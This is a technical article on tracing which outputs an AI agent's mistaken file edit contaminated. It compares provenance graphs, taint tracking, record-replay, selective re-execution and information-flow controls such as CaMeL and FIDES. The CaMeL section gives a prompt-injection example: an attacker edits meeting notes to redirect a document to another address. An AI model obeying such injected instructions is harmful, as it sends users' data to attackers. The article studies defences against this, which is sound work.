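A process that reads six bytes therefore needs 3 bits per tag. RTAG rounds this up to whole bytes, and no replay in its tests needed more than three bytes per tag. Its complete tag tables took 52% to 68% less memory than DataTracker's.

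Permanent tags also carry a version number, which goes up each time a program writes to that part of a file. If a person corrects the lamp's price, the next night's job reads a later version, so RTAG can separate that job's reports from those that used the agent's price. Agent-Warden, by contrast, would keep marking the corrected file.

Ji and colleagues tested RTAG with 15 queries in six scenarios, including data theft through a version-control server and a file that spread among 12 computers. They report that RTAG's results matched the known data flows in every query. This is stronger evidence than RAIN's evaluation, but the attacks were staged, and a single accuracy figure does not separate false dependencies from missed ones.

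The replays took between 79 and 705 seconds, 64% to 92% less time than running them in sequence. RTAG added 4.84% to the running time of SPEC CPU2006 and up to 50% to tasks that mainly used the disk or network. It stored between 2.5 and 4 GB a day for a desktop and about 1.5 GB for a small version-control server. RTAG must run on every computer that the investigator wants to trace data through.

### Threads, old kernels and private data

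Programs with several threads are the hardest to replay exactly. Suppose two threads each add a number to the same total without a lock to make them take turns. If both read the old total before either writes a new one, one of the additions is lost. Arnold logs the order in which threads use locks, but this program uses none, so the replay may produce a different total from the original run.

When a replay diverges this way, Arnold searches for the conflicting instructions and adds code to record their order in future runs. This does not directly repair the recording an investigator already has. Devecsery and colleagues saw few such conflicts in practice, and they suspect that trying the possible orders would usually recover the original run. PANDA avoids the problem by giving the virtual machine a single processor core, which slows parallel programs.

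The published systems are also old. Devecsery and colleagues and both of Ji's teams ran their tests on Ubuntu 12.04, a version of Linux from 2012. Arnold and RAIN depend on kernel code and a modified system library, which would have to be adapted to a current system. The recorder would also have to cover newer facilities such as io_uring, because a replay can go wrong if the log is missing even one input.

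Recordings also create a privacy problem, because a log that can recreate everything a program held in memory includes any passwords, private messages and contents of deleted files that were there. Devecsery and colleagues suggest removing a sensitive process from the log and substituting a small program that produces the same output. Later programs could still replay correctly, but the investigator could no longer trace data through the removed process. If an agent handled customer records, removing them from the log might also remove the evidence of what the agent's edit affected.

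### Replaying an agent without calling its model

An agent's software is an ordinary program that receives a hosted language model's replies as data from the network. A recorder such as RAIN would save those replies in its log. During the replay, the agent would receive the same replies from the log and take the same steps, even if the model was no longer available. Encryption should not prevent this, because the log would also contain the random numbers the software used to set up the connection.

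Calling the model again would be a poor substitute because hosted models can give different replies even on their most predictable setting, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed repeated its replies exactly.

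Several recent tools save the model's replies without recording the whole process. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a proxy program that sits between the agent and the model, saves each request and reply to a file, and later plays them back. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) also uses a proxy. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records tool calls and routing decisions as well as model calls. Recording took 23 microseconds per call, and 20 replays of six short test runs were identical and made no model calls. The tests used a simulated model with fixed replies, so they show that the replay mechanism works but did not test recording a real model.

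These tools add very little overhead because they leave out most of what byte-level tracking needs. Chronicle saves a tool call's input and output, but not what the tool does in between. If an agent ran the nightly job as a tool, Chronicle would save the command and whatever the tool returned, but not how the job used prices.csv. An investigator could still use the log to find the right command, then get the details from that command's process-level recording.

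Some tools replay only part of the agent's run. *NovaFabric* (September 2026) reports that its replay used stored model replies but still sent tool calls to the live environment. In one test, the replayed agent tried to connect to a real remote computer. An investigator who replayed a damaging session this way could repeat the damage. A second paper of the same title (October 2026) describes a later version that returns stored results for tools that use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

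Commercial software offers more detailed recordings. Undo's *Overcoming the limitations of coding agents in complex software systems* describes a recorder that captures a program's complete execution. A coding agent can query the recording to find out, for example, why a variable changed. Undo presents the recorder as a debugging tool, but its recordings should also contain the information needed for byte-level taint tracking.

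Stored replies are reliable only while the agent makes the same requests. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) files each model reply under a hash, a short code calculated from the entire request. If someone corrects the lamp's price and the new price appears in the request, the hash changes and the stored reply no longer matches. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes a similar problem with stored tool results. The replay needs a rule for handling any tool call that is not in the recording.

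## Re-running a program without the agent's write

To test the difference standard directly, the investigator can restore prices.csv to its earlier contents and run the nightly job again. Any difference between the old and new reports shows what the edit changed. An exact replay would not show this, because it repeats the agent's mistake.

Comparing the two runs shows the write's influence even when no tagged bytes reach the output. With the lamp's price back at 40, "REVIEW" becomes "OK". Restoring a deleted row corrects the lighting average, and undoing the agent's edit to the script changes every average. If the agent turned backups off, the new run produces a backup file that the original run did not. The comparison shows no difference when a price change disappears in rounding.

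Re-running one job takes little time. But other programs may have read its reports, and re-running everything since the edit could take as long as the original work.

### Retro: re-running only what changed

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes how Retro limits re-execution. During normal use, Retro logs system calls with their arguments and results, and takes periodic snapshots of the file system. It stores only a short hash of the data that programs read from files, which is enough to check later whether another read would return the same data.

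Once someone has identified the unwanted action, Retro replaces it with a harmless one, such as a program that does nothing. For the agent's edit, the repair would go as follows:

1. Retro restores prices.csv from a snapshot taken before the edit and repeats any legitimate writes to the file since then.
2. It searches the log for later actions that used the file. The nightly job would now read different data, so Retro runs it again.
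3. The new price report has a different lighting average. The stock and hours reports come out the same.
4. Retro runs again any program that read the price report, and skips those that read only the other two.
5. If a program produces the same output as before, the repair stops there. A summary that copies only the furniture average is one example.

Retro can also re-run just part of a program. For example, logging in to a Linux computer involves searching the password file. If an attacker has added an account to that file, Retro repeats the search for another user's entry. Because the result is the same, Retro doesn't re-run the rest of that user's login.

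In one test, an attacker had edited a script that converts documents to PDF so that it also started a malicious program. Retro ran the original script again. The script called the conversion programs with the same arguments as before, so Retro did not rerun those programs. It then undid what the malicious program had done.

The table shows how much work these comparisons saved in four attacks. The counts include processes, files and calls to library functions.

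| Attack | Objects repaired | Objects repaired without comparing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a password | 7 | 724 |
| Deleted log entries | 99 | 100 |
| Edited the PDF script, added an account | 190 | 874 |
| Altered the remote-login program | 880 | 880 |

Comparing inputs saved nothing in the last case because every later login had used the altered program. An agent's edit to a widely used program, such as the command-line shell, could have the same result.

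Kim and colleagues tested ten scenarios, including the six from Taser's evaluation, and reported no false positives or false negatives. Six of the ten needed no help from the user, two needed the user to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and two required the user to redo some work by hand. The tests included only a little legitimate activity after each attack, and weeks of ordinary work would probably produce more conflicts.

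Retro slowed a website for submitting conference papers by 35% and would have logged about 4 GB a day. Compiling the Linux kernel took 557 seconds with Retro instead of 295, and a server sending small files handled less than half as many requests. Either workload would produce 100 to 150 GB of logs a day if it ran continuously. A spare processor core cut the overhead to between 18% and 33% for the kernel and file server tests, and to almost nothing for the conference site. A coding agent that compiles software all day is more like the kernel test than the conference site.

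Retro repairs a single computer. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, describes an early prototype that extends Retro's method to several computers.

### LDX: two runs side by side

Running a program again later means recreating the conditions of the original run. *LDX* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2016) avoids much of this difficulty by running two copies at once. One copy runs normally, while the other receives a changed input but takes most of its system-call results, including the time, from the first. LDX then compares what the two copies send to each output. If the contents differ, or only one copy produces the output, the output depends on the changed input.

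The changed input may send the copies down different branches, so LDX has to work out which system calls correspond. It does this with a counter in each copy. Let c(n) be the largest number of system calls on any path from the start of a function to point n. As the program moves from point p to point n, it adds

c(n) − c(p)

to its counter. A branch with fewer system calls therefore gets an extra addition to make up the difference. Suppose the nightly job opens and reads a file of review rules only when a product costs more than 100:

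| Point in the job | Counter with price 400 | Counter with price 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Read prices.csv | 1 | 1 |
| Open the review rules | 2 | not reached |
| Read the review rules | 3 | not reached |
| Branches rejoin | 3 | 3, after adding 2 |
| Write the price report | 4 | 4 |

The two write calls have the same counter value, so LDX compares them. A copy that gets ahead waits for the other. In loops that make system calls, the copies also wait for each other after each pass and then reset their counters.

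Kwon and colleagues compared LDX with two byte-level trackers on 22 programs. LDX found 340 outputs or other checked points that depended on the chosen inputs, while Taintgrind found 107 and libdft found 68. In one case, a setting in source code determined whether the compiler gcc included an extra file. The setting affected the compiler's output only through a branch, and both trackers missed the dependence.

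Kwon and colleagues checked LDX's 340 results and found no false positives. But they had no independent list of all the real dependencies, so LDX's own recall is unknown. The trackers' shares of 31% and 20% are upper limits on their recall only if all of LDX's results are correct. The LDX results suggest that this family of methods is more accurate than taint analysis for influence through branches, although Li and colleagues rate taint analysis as more accurate.

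LDX increased running time by an average of 6.08%, while libdft slowed programs by about six times. However, LDX's second copy of the program needs its own processor core and roughly doubles memory use. LDX also requires the program's source code.

LDX normally changes an input value by one, because it looks for outputs that change whenever the input does. This can miss the effect of an agent's mistake. A lamp priced at 401 still gets the label "REVIEW", so LDX would report no dependency. The investigator would instead have to give one copy of the program the file as it was before the edit.

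### MCI: using the results to read ordinary logs

Few people would run two copies of every program all day. Kwon, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *MCI*, instead use LDX in advance to learn how programs behave, then apply what they learn to ordinary audit logs:

1. An analyst runs a program under LDX on a typical task, such as copying text between files in Vim.
2. MCI changes each input in turn and notes which later system calls change.
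3. It replaces the names of particular files with symbols. The result is a general pattern of system calls with links between them.
4. MCI finds sequences in the audit log that match the pattern and adds the same links to them.

Many patterns look alike in a long log, so MCI starts with calls that involve the same file, which are easy to connect, and uses them to narrow the search for the rest.

The main test used a week of logs from 16 programs, with 3.7 billion events. MCI made no measurable errors for 12 of the programs. Its highest false-positive rate was 8.3%, for Firefox, and its highest false-negative rate was 5.2%, for the file-sharing program Transmission. In a separate sample of 100 files and network connections, BEEP's execution units had a false-positive rate of 12.8%, compared with 0.1% for MCI. LDX supplied the correct answers for these tests, so the tests would not reveal a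 dependency that LDX cannot detect.

Building each pattern took about four minutes, but matching patterns to the week's log took four days. The nightly job would suit MCI well because it does the same thing every night. A pattern could link prices.csv to only the price report, without any extra recording. But it would show only that the report depends on the file, not whether a particular edit changed the report. If the agent edited the job's script, the pattern might no longer be right, and a script the agent had just written would have no pattern.

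### Differences that the edit did not cause

If the investigator reruns the nightly job the next morning, all three reports will have a new date. A simple comparison would then flag all three, giving a precision of 1/3. The investigator can avoid this by giving the job the original time from a recording.

A re-run also has to restore the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a test environment for AI agents at 24 points, then restored it and continued with a fixed set of rules instead of a language model. The environment made tools fail at random. The continuation differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases at a 5% failure rate and in 20 of 24 at 20%, even though both runs had started from the same random seed. The saved copies had left out the position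 in the random sequence, and restoring it removed every difference.

The restored runs had all produced the same results, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. An investigator should therefore run the job once with the agent's edit still in place and compare the results with the original reports. If the two differ, something other than the edit has changed.

Even with the same random numbers, an edit can have effects that don't need repair. Suppose the job draws a random number for each row to choose products for a stock check. Restoring a deleted row shifts the numbers for every later row, so the job chooses different products, although the original choice was just as good. Kim and colleagues had a similar problem with Retro. Removing an attacker's account freed its user number, so recreating Alice's account would have given her a different number and forced Retro to repeat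 her whole session. So they made Retro try her original number first.

Timing can also change the results for programs with several threads. Kwon and colleagues ran five such programs 100 times each under LDX. Three had the same number of dependent outputs every time. The count for x264, a video encoder that reports its own speed, ranged from 350 to 353, and the count for the download program axel ranged from 813 to 834.

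### Two causes, either of which is enough

Suppose the agent raises the lamp's price to 400 and also turns on a setting that marks every product "REVIEW". Undoing either write alone leaves the lamp labeled "REVIEW", so testing the writes one at a time would rule out both, although together they caused the wrong label.

The simplest solution is to undo all the agent's writes at once. If the label then changes, the investigator can test smaller groups to find the writes responsible, but ten writes have 1,024 possible combinations. If a person had turned on the setting deliberately, the label would be correct with or without the agent's price change, and the re-run would correctly show no difference.

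Shapley values can divide responsibility among causes by averaging the effect of adding each cause over every possible order. In this example, whichever write comes first changes the label and the other adds nothing, so each gets a share of 1/2. *Causal Agent Replay* estimates these shares by sampling. In a simulated case where two steps had to go wrong together, its estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct 0.455 each. But an investigator can't use these shares to choose a single write to undo, because undoing either one alone here would not change the label.

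### Effects outside the computer

If the nightly job emails the price report to customers, a second run must not send it again. LDX's second copy skips output that matches the first copy's. If the new network traffic differs from the original, Retro lets the administrator ignore the change, send the new data or deal with it by hand. When a repair changes what a user would have seen on the screen, Retro emails the user the differences.

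Neither approach can recover what the outside world would have done. A customer who saw a lamp priced at 400 may have bought one elsewhere, and no log contains the order they would have placed at 40. Encrypted connections are also hard to repeat, because both sides agree on new keys each time. After the attack on the remote-login program, Retro could only prompt the administrator to redo each session, which Kim and colleagues admit would be impractical on a real system.

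Agents whose tools send messages or make payments have the same problem. Wang and colleagues say that re-running such a tool requires either a version of it that can be reset or a separate action that compensates for the first run.

### When a language model is part of the program

Suppose the nightly job also sends the price averages to a hosted language model, which writes a short commentary for managers. Restoring the lamp's price changes the lighting average in the prompt from 230 to 50. The recorded reply was to the old prompt, so the job has to call the model again. But the model might have written a different commentary even with the same prompt.

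Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that analysts should represent a language model as nondeterministic when they ask what it would have written if its prompt had been different. The changed prompt then has a range of possible replies, so the investigator needs to sample repeatedly with both the original prompt and the changed one.

Comparing the replies word for word would nearly always find a difference, so the investigator has to choose something to count, such as whether the commentary recommends a price cut. If this happens in a share p₁ of K runs with the edit and a share p₀ of K runs without it, the estimated effect is p₁ − p₀, with an approximate 95% margin of error of

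±1.96 √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / K].

When both shares are near one half, 20 runs of each version give a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 190 runs of each. Even then, the runs only estimate how much the edit changed the probability of a given output. If the model recommends a price cut in 90% of runs with the edit and 30% without it, the edit probably contributed to the original recommendation, but more runs cannot show what the model would have written that night without it.

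*Causal Agent Replay* describes another problem, which is that running an agent again from an early step produces new replies at every later step, so even an irrelevant step can seem to matter. This is another reason to take new samples with the edit in place instead of relying on the original run alone. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a test that removes one document from an agent's search results, keeps the steps before that point and runs the rest again. The test attributes every later difference to the missing document, which is safe only if the model would have given the same replies with the document still there.

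An agent's runs can also diverge so much that there is little left to compare. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a test that removed a web-browsing agent's chosen action from its list of options. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and changed runs in only 28.1% of pairs. If a coding agent's runs diverged this much, the second might create entirely different files, and the investigator could compare only the overall results.

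Some model calls need no new samples. If the nightly job sends a separate prompt for each report, restoring the lamp's price leaves the stock and hours prompts unchanged. The second run can reuse the recorded replies to those two prompts, just as Retro skips actions whose inputs match. Only the price commentary needs repeated sampling.

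## Choosing the level of detail for different kinds of agent writes

The level of detail an investigator needs depends on what the agent changed and which programs read it afterwards. A process-file graph shows exactly what some writes contaminated, but even byte-level tracking gives the wrong answer for others.

### When the process-file graph is enough

A forward query starts from one altered file, so a process's other inputs don't matter. If a process writes m outputs after reading the file but only u of them depend on it, the graph flags all m, and m − u of those flags are false.

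A short command usually writes one output. If someone runs `sort prices.csv > sorted.csv` after the agent's edit, m and u are both 1 and the graph is exact, although `sort` also loads libraries and language settings. The main exception is a command that uses only part of the file. `head -n 5 prices.csv > sample.csv` copies the first five lines, so if the lamp is on line 40, the graph wrongly flags `sample.csv`.

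The graph is also exact when a process last read the file before the agent changed it. Suppose a web server reads its settings at 8:00, the agent edits them at 14:00 and nobody restarts the server. The ordering rule correctly marks everything the server writes that day as uncontaminated.

Finer tracking is most useful for long-lived shared processes, such as database servers, text editors, browsers and the agent's own process. If a database server answers 1,000 queries after the agent changes a row, and only five of the answers use that row, a process-file graph flags all 1,000 answers, and 995 of those flags are false.

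### Five writes compared

The table applies each method to five kinds of write. The entries follow from the methods' rules and are not measurements. "Byte-level tracking" refers only to the data rules unless the entry mentions another rule.

| Agent's write | Process-file graph | Execution units | Byte-level tracking | Re-running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A price in a file that `sort` then reads | Flags the sorted copy, correctly | Same result | Tags the copied price but misses the change in row order | Shows every changed line |
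| A row in a shared database | Flags everything the server sends or writes afterwards | Separates the queries, but a shared cache can rejoin them or lose a link | Finds copies of the value, misses its effect on counts and filters | Exact if the later queries can run in order on a restored copy |
| A configuration flag | Flags every output of any program that read the file afterwards | Little help, since one setting can affect every unit | Misses the flag's effect; the branch rule may blame every setting | Exact if the program is repeatable |
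| A source file, compiled and run | Flags the program and everything it writes | Little help with compiling, some with a long-running program | Probably loses the tags in the compiler | Rebuilding shows whether the program changed at all |
| A note that another agent reads | Flags everything that agent writes afterwards | Loses links between tool calls unless the conversation is marked | Stops at a remote language model | Estimates a change in probability |

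For the database, the most useful record may be the server's query log. An investigator can restore the row the agent changed in a copy of the database, then repeat the later queries on that copy. If one of those queries counts the products that cost more than 100, restoring the lamp's price to 40 lowers the count by one. Byte-level tracking would miss this effect because the price affects the count only through a branch.

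The coarse graph works well for a configuration flag that affects every output, such as the tax setting in a job that only prints prices, because all the outputs are wrong and the graph marks them all. If the flag affects only one report out of three, re-running the job is better than tracking bytes, for the reasons given earlier about branches and parsers.

The process-file graph also works well for compiling, because a build often starts a separate compiler process for each source file, and each process writes one output. False links appear later, when the finished program runs. If the agent broke a function that the program used for only one of its 50 output files, the graph flags all 50. Rebuilding from the old source can rule out contamination in some cases before anyone examines the outputs. If the agent changed only a comment, the two builds may produce identical programs, and the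 search can stop there, as it does in Retro when a repeated action gives the same result.

### Why tracking stops at a remote model

Suppose the agent writes the wrong price for the lamp in notes.md, and a second agent reads the note and writes a sales plan. A tracker can tag the note's bytes and follow them into the request that the second agent's software sends to a hosted model. As with any remote service, the reply arrives from the network as new bytes, without the note's tags.

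The cautious remedy is to give the whole reply the tags of the whole prompt:

T[reply] = T[message 1] ∪ T[message 2] ∪ … ∪ T[message n]

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through language models as an open problem and this union as the only safe assumption for now.

Running the model locally would not solve the problem, even with a tracker that covered graphics processors. The model uses the entire prompt to calculate a score for every possible next word, so each score would have all of the prompt's tags. The software then compares the scores to pick a word and looks up its text in a table. That word would have no tags under the data rules and all of the prompt's tags under the branch and pointer rules.

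The union also grows, because each reply becomes part of the next prompt and no message ever loses a tag. Security researchers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it with different numbers and mixes of agents and different connections between them. Some designs slowed the spread of labels, but none could fully prevent it.

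### CaMeL: tags on the values in a plan

Some systems limit label creep by keeping most data out of the agent's main conversation. Their developers designed them to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in data an agent will read, but their labels can also help trace a bad write.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how one of these systems, Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), works:

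1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does not read any untrusted data.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
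5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

In Willison's example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes could substitute another address. CaMeL cannot stop the quarantined model from returning the wrong address, but it tags the address as coming from the notes, so a policy can refuse to send the document there.

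CaMeL could also separate the outputs of the four tool calls considered earlier, in which an agent read prices.csv and stock.csv and then wrote a summary of the prices and a note about the stock. A plan for that task might contain these lines:

```
prices  = read_file("prices.csv")
stock   = read_file("stock.csv")
summary = ask_model("Summarise the prices", prices)
note    = ask_model("Describe the stock", stock)
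```

The summary gets the tag of prices.csv and the note gets the tag of stock.csv. Marking the whole conversation would have linked both outputs to both files. The separation is possible because the model that wrote the plan never read either file. A coding agent often has to read a file before deciding what to do next, so such work is harder to plan this way.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that CaMeL updates a variable's tags only on the branch that the program takes. Suppose a plan sets `warn` to "yes" and then changes it to "no" if the lamp costs less than 100. With the agent's price of 400, `warn` stays "yes" and gets no tag from the price, even though its value depends on the price. Byte-level trackers also miss dependencies that come from skipped assignments.

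CaMeL also treats each tool as a single step. If the plan runs the nightly job, the interpreter can tag what the job returns, but it does not record how the job used its three input files.

Researchers have mostly measured how much useful work CaMeL allows. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a 77% success rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate on the banking tasks. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and a task that involves checking ten emails can take more than ten extra seconds.

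When one agent writes a note for another, the tags have to reach the second agent along with the text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an extension that keeps the record of a value's sources when one agent passes the value directly to another. A note left in an ordinary file would need another way to store its tags. *Ghost in the Agent* tracks reads and writes of an agent's memory, among other events, and its tags record the original event, its time and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

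### FIDES: hiding data from the conversation

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that hides a tool result from the main model only if reading it would add a more restrictive label to the conversation. FIDES stores the hidden result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the name to another tool, query a quarantined model about the contents, or open the variable, which adds its label to the conversation.

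The labels usually record whether data is trusted and whether it is secret. A label can also be the set of everyone who may have written the data. If A, B or C may have written one document and B, C or D may have written another, a text that combines them gets the label {A, B, C, D}. For an investigation, the set could contain individual agent writes instead of people.

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent that keeps one label for its whole conversation. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that each completed with the model GPT-4o without attacks.

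| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

With a single label, the checks stopped the basic agent from completing at least half the office, banking and Slack tasks it could otherwise do. FIDES lost far fewer tasks to the checks, though it completed fewer without them because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES without checks came within 6.3% of the basic agent. The checks also stopped every real attack in the benchmark, while 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without them.

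These losses do not measure how many labels were wrong. Many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policy refuses because the file did influence the action. The losses also depend on the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies in the same enforcement system, and agents completed 62.5% of the AgentDojo tasks under a policy based on where data came from and 33.2% under the FIDES label policy.

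FIDES does not track influence through the agent's choice of actions. If the model reads the lamp's price and therefore chooses to write a discount plan instead of a stock plan, the data labels do not record the price's influence on that choice. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because closing it would block too many ordinary tasks.

### ActPlane: several labels in the operating system

CaMeL and FIDES lose track of data once a tool starts a script or another program. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead follows labels through the operating system, mainly to enforce project rules such as running the tests before saving a version of the code.

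Like Agent-Warden, ActPlane runs in the Linux kernel and labels whole processes and files. But ActPlane gives each process, file or network endpoint 64 label bits instead of one, and passes them all on with a single "or" operation. If prices.csv and notes.md have different labels, an investigator can tell their descendants apart without searching the graph.

Someone has to define each label by naming a program, file or network address as a source. An agent can add new labels while it is running, but an unexpected edit to a file that nobody had named yet would have no label of its own. In a session with more than 64 sources, some sources would have to share a label.

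Adding more labels does not solve the n-by-m problem, because the nightly job would collect the labels of all three input files and pass them all to every report. ActPlane never removes a label from a process or file during normal tracking. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess without the inherited labels when too many build up, but this could lose a real dependency if the parent had passed contaminated data to the subprocess.

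Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 recorded stretches of coding-agent work, 114 of which broke a project rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while FIDES and two other systems that check tool calls detected 34% to 40%. The gap was widest when a script or an innocent-looking command carried out the forbidden operation. Many of ActPlane's misses came from rules that were too narrow, and revising the rules once raised its detection rate to 94.7%. These rates depend on the rules as well as the tracking, and do not show how many labels were false.

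With 32 rules, ActPlane added 1.9% to the time needed to replay an agent's tool calls and 6.5% to the time needed to build the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. ActPlane does not examine file contents. It also missed changes that an agent made inside a service, such as an edit to a database, so it would not solve the shared-row problem.

### False dependencies in real agent work

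No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many links in a process-file graph of real agent work are false. Zheng and colleagues did not measure this for ActPlane, nor did Cui and colleagues for Agent-Warden. The best available figures, RAIN's 29% to 91%, come from five staged attacks in 2017.

The nearest recent measurement comes from *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose main test covered 2,842 places in open-source programs where the code inserts data into a prompt and sends it to a language model. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the reply, because the model ignored them, could not use them or refused the request. A rule that links the reply to every input would therefore be right for about 86% to 88% of inputs.

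That is much better than most coarse graphs in RAIN's tests, but these prompts are probably easier than an agent's. A program usually puts data in a prompt because it needs an answer about that data, whereas an agent's conversation also contains everything it read earlier in the session. Xu and colleagues also used a language model to invent plausible data from the surrounding code, and three other models to judge which inputs the replies had used. On a sample of 200 inputs, two of the researchers substantially agreed with the models' judgements.

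Their tool, Sightline, removes some of the false links. It runs an open model over the recorded prompt and reply and measures attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier text as it produces each word. A classifier trained on labelled examples then identifies which inputs the reply used. When Xu and colleagues set it to miss about 1% of real links, it removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the false ones, depending on the model. Analysing each call took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. Sightline also worked for closed models, by running a different, open model over the same text.

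In a test with AgentDojo, Sightline removed half of the false labels from an agent's tool calls, with a miss rate of 3.9%. AgentDojo is a simulation, so the test did not measure ordinary agent work.

Even a low miss rate adds up over a long chain. If influence passes through ten model calls, and the tool has an independent 1% chance of missing each link, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. After 50 calls it is about 39%, so removing links this way is safer for a single reply than for a whole session.

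### A staged investigation

An investigator can combine the methods, starting with the cheapest and using the others only on what remains:

1. **Query the coarse graph.** Start from the altered file and the time of the write, and collect everything the write could have reached. Add flows that the recorder is known to miss, such as pipes or changes inside a database.
2. **Check the order of events.** Remove any output that a process wrote before it read contaminated data. A forward query that compares times does this automatically, but a graph that merges repeated events needs a separate check of the log.
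3. **Split the remaining processes into units.** Separate requests, documents or agent sessions where the program has clear boundaries. Keep units together if they share a cache or a conversation.
4. **Replay with byte-level tracking.** Use this for copied or calculated data. If the agent changed a setting, deleted a row or edited code, go straight to step 5.
5. **Re-run what remains in doubt.** Restore the old version, run the program again and compare the outputs. Repeat the run with the agent's version too, to check for differences that the edit did not cause.

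The first two steps can remove outputs safely if the log is complete. Step 3 is safe only if nothing passes between units unseen. In step 4, a tag is good evidence that data from the edit reached an output, but a missing tag does not clear the output, because the edit may have affected it through a branch.

Some outputs may still be uncertain, especially if a remote model helped produce them, and they should stay marked that way. Wong and Chen argue that a false attribution can do more damage than an admitted unknown, because it may lead people to blame one agent for something another did.

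### An invented session

All the numbers in this example are invented. At 14:00 an agent changes the lamp's price to 400 in prices.csv and repeats the mistake in notes.md. By the next morning, four groups of programs have read one of the files:

- Twelve short commands have each written one file from prices.csv.
- A report server has written 240 reports, 90 of them before it first read the altered prices.
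- The nightly job has written its three reports.
- Another agent has written 40 files, 25 of them before it read the note.

The table shows how many outputs remain suspect after each step. The last column gives the number that the mistake really changed.

| Program | All outputs | After checking order | After splitting into units | After byte-level tracking | Really contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
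| Short commands | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Report server | 240 | 150 | 30 | 8 | 9 |
| Nightly job | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Other agent | 40 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| **Total** | **295** | **180** | **60** | **33** | **23** |

After the server's work is split into requests, 120 reports that had nothing to do with prices are no longer suspect. The other agent's 15 files all remain suspect, because they came from one conversation and byte-level tracking cannot follow the note through the remote model.

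In the server's row, one of the eight tagged reports is a false positive, because the edit did not change the rounded price it shows. Byte-level tracking also misses two untagged reports that contain the word "REVIEW" because of the wrong price. Of the 33 outputs that remain suspect, 21 are contaminated. Precision was 13% (23/180) after the check of order and is now 64% (21/33), but recall has fallen from 100% to 91% (21/23).

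### When finer analysis pays

Finer analysis is worthwhile if it costs less than the mistakes it prevents. Let pᵢ be the probability that output i is contaminated, R the cost of reverting a clean output and L the cost of leaving a contaminated one in place. Without further analysis, the investigator can either revert the output or leave it, and the cheaper choice has an expected cost of

min(pᵢL, (1 − pᵢ)R).

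Suppose an analysis costs A, misses a share m of the contaminated outputs and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones. It pays when

A + Σ[pᵢmL + (1 − pᵢ)fR] < Σ min(pᵢL, (1 − pᵢ)R).

If the analysis makes no errors, m and f are zero, so A only has to be less than the expected loss from acting without the analysis.

Suppose that in the invented session, reverting a clean output wastes 10 minutes and leaving a contaminated one wastes two hours, counting computer time and working time equally. After the check of order, the simple choice that wastes the least time is to revert all 180 suspect outputs. Since 157 of them are clean, this wastes 157 × 10 = 1,570 minutes. Splitting the processes into units reduces the suspects to 60, of which 37 are clean, and cuts the waste to 370 minutes. This saves 1,200 minutes, so it is worth spending up to 20 hours on the split.

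Byte-level tracking saves much less time here. It leaves 33 outputs under suspicion, 12 of them clean, so reverting all 33 wastes 120 minutes. The two contaminated outputs it missed add another 240. The total is 360 minutes, so the tracking would have to take less than 10 minutes to save any time. If each missed output added 30 minutes instead of two hours, the tracking would save time as long as it took less than 190 minutes.

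Re-running is a better choice for 45 of the 60 suspects, those from the short commands, the server and the nightly job. At two minutes each, the re-runs take 90 minutes and save the 26 clean outputs, worth 260 minutes. Checking the other agent's 15 files may not be worthwhile. If a person needs 10 minutes to read each one, checking takes 150 minutes and saves 11 clean files worth 110 minutes, so reverting all 15 loses less time.

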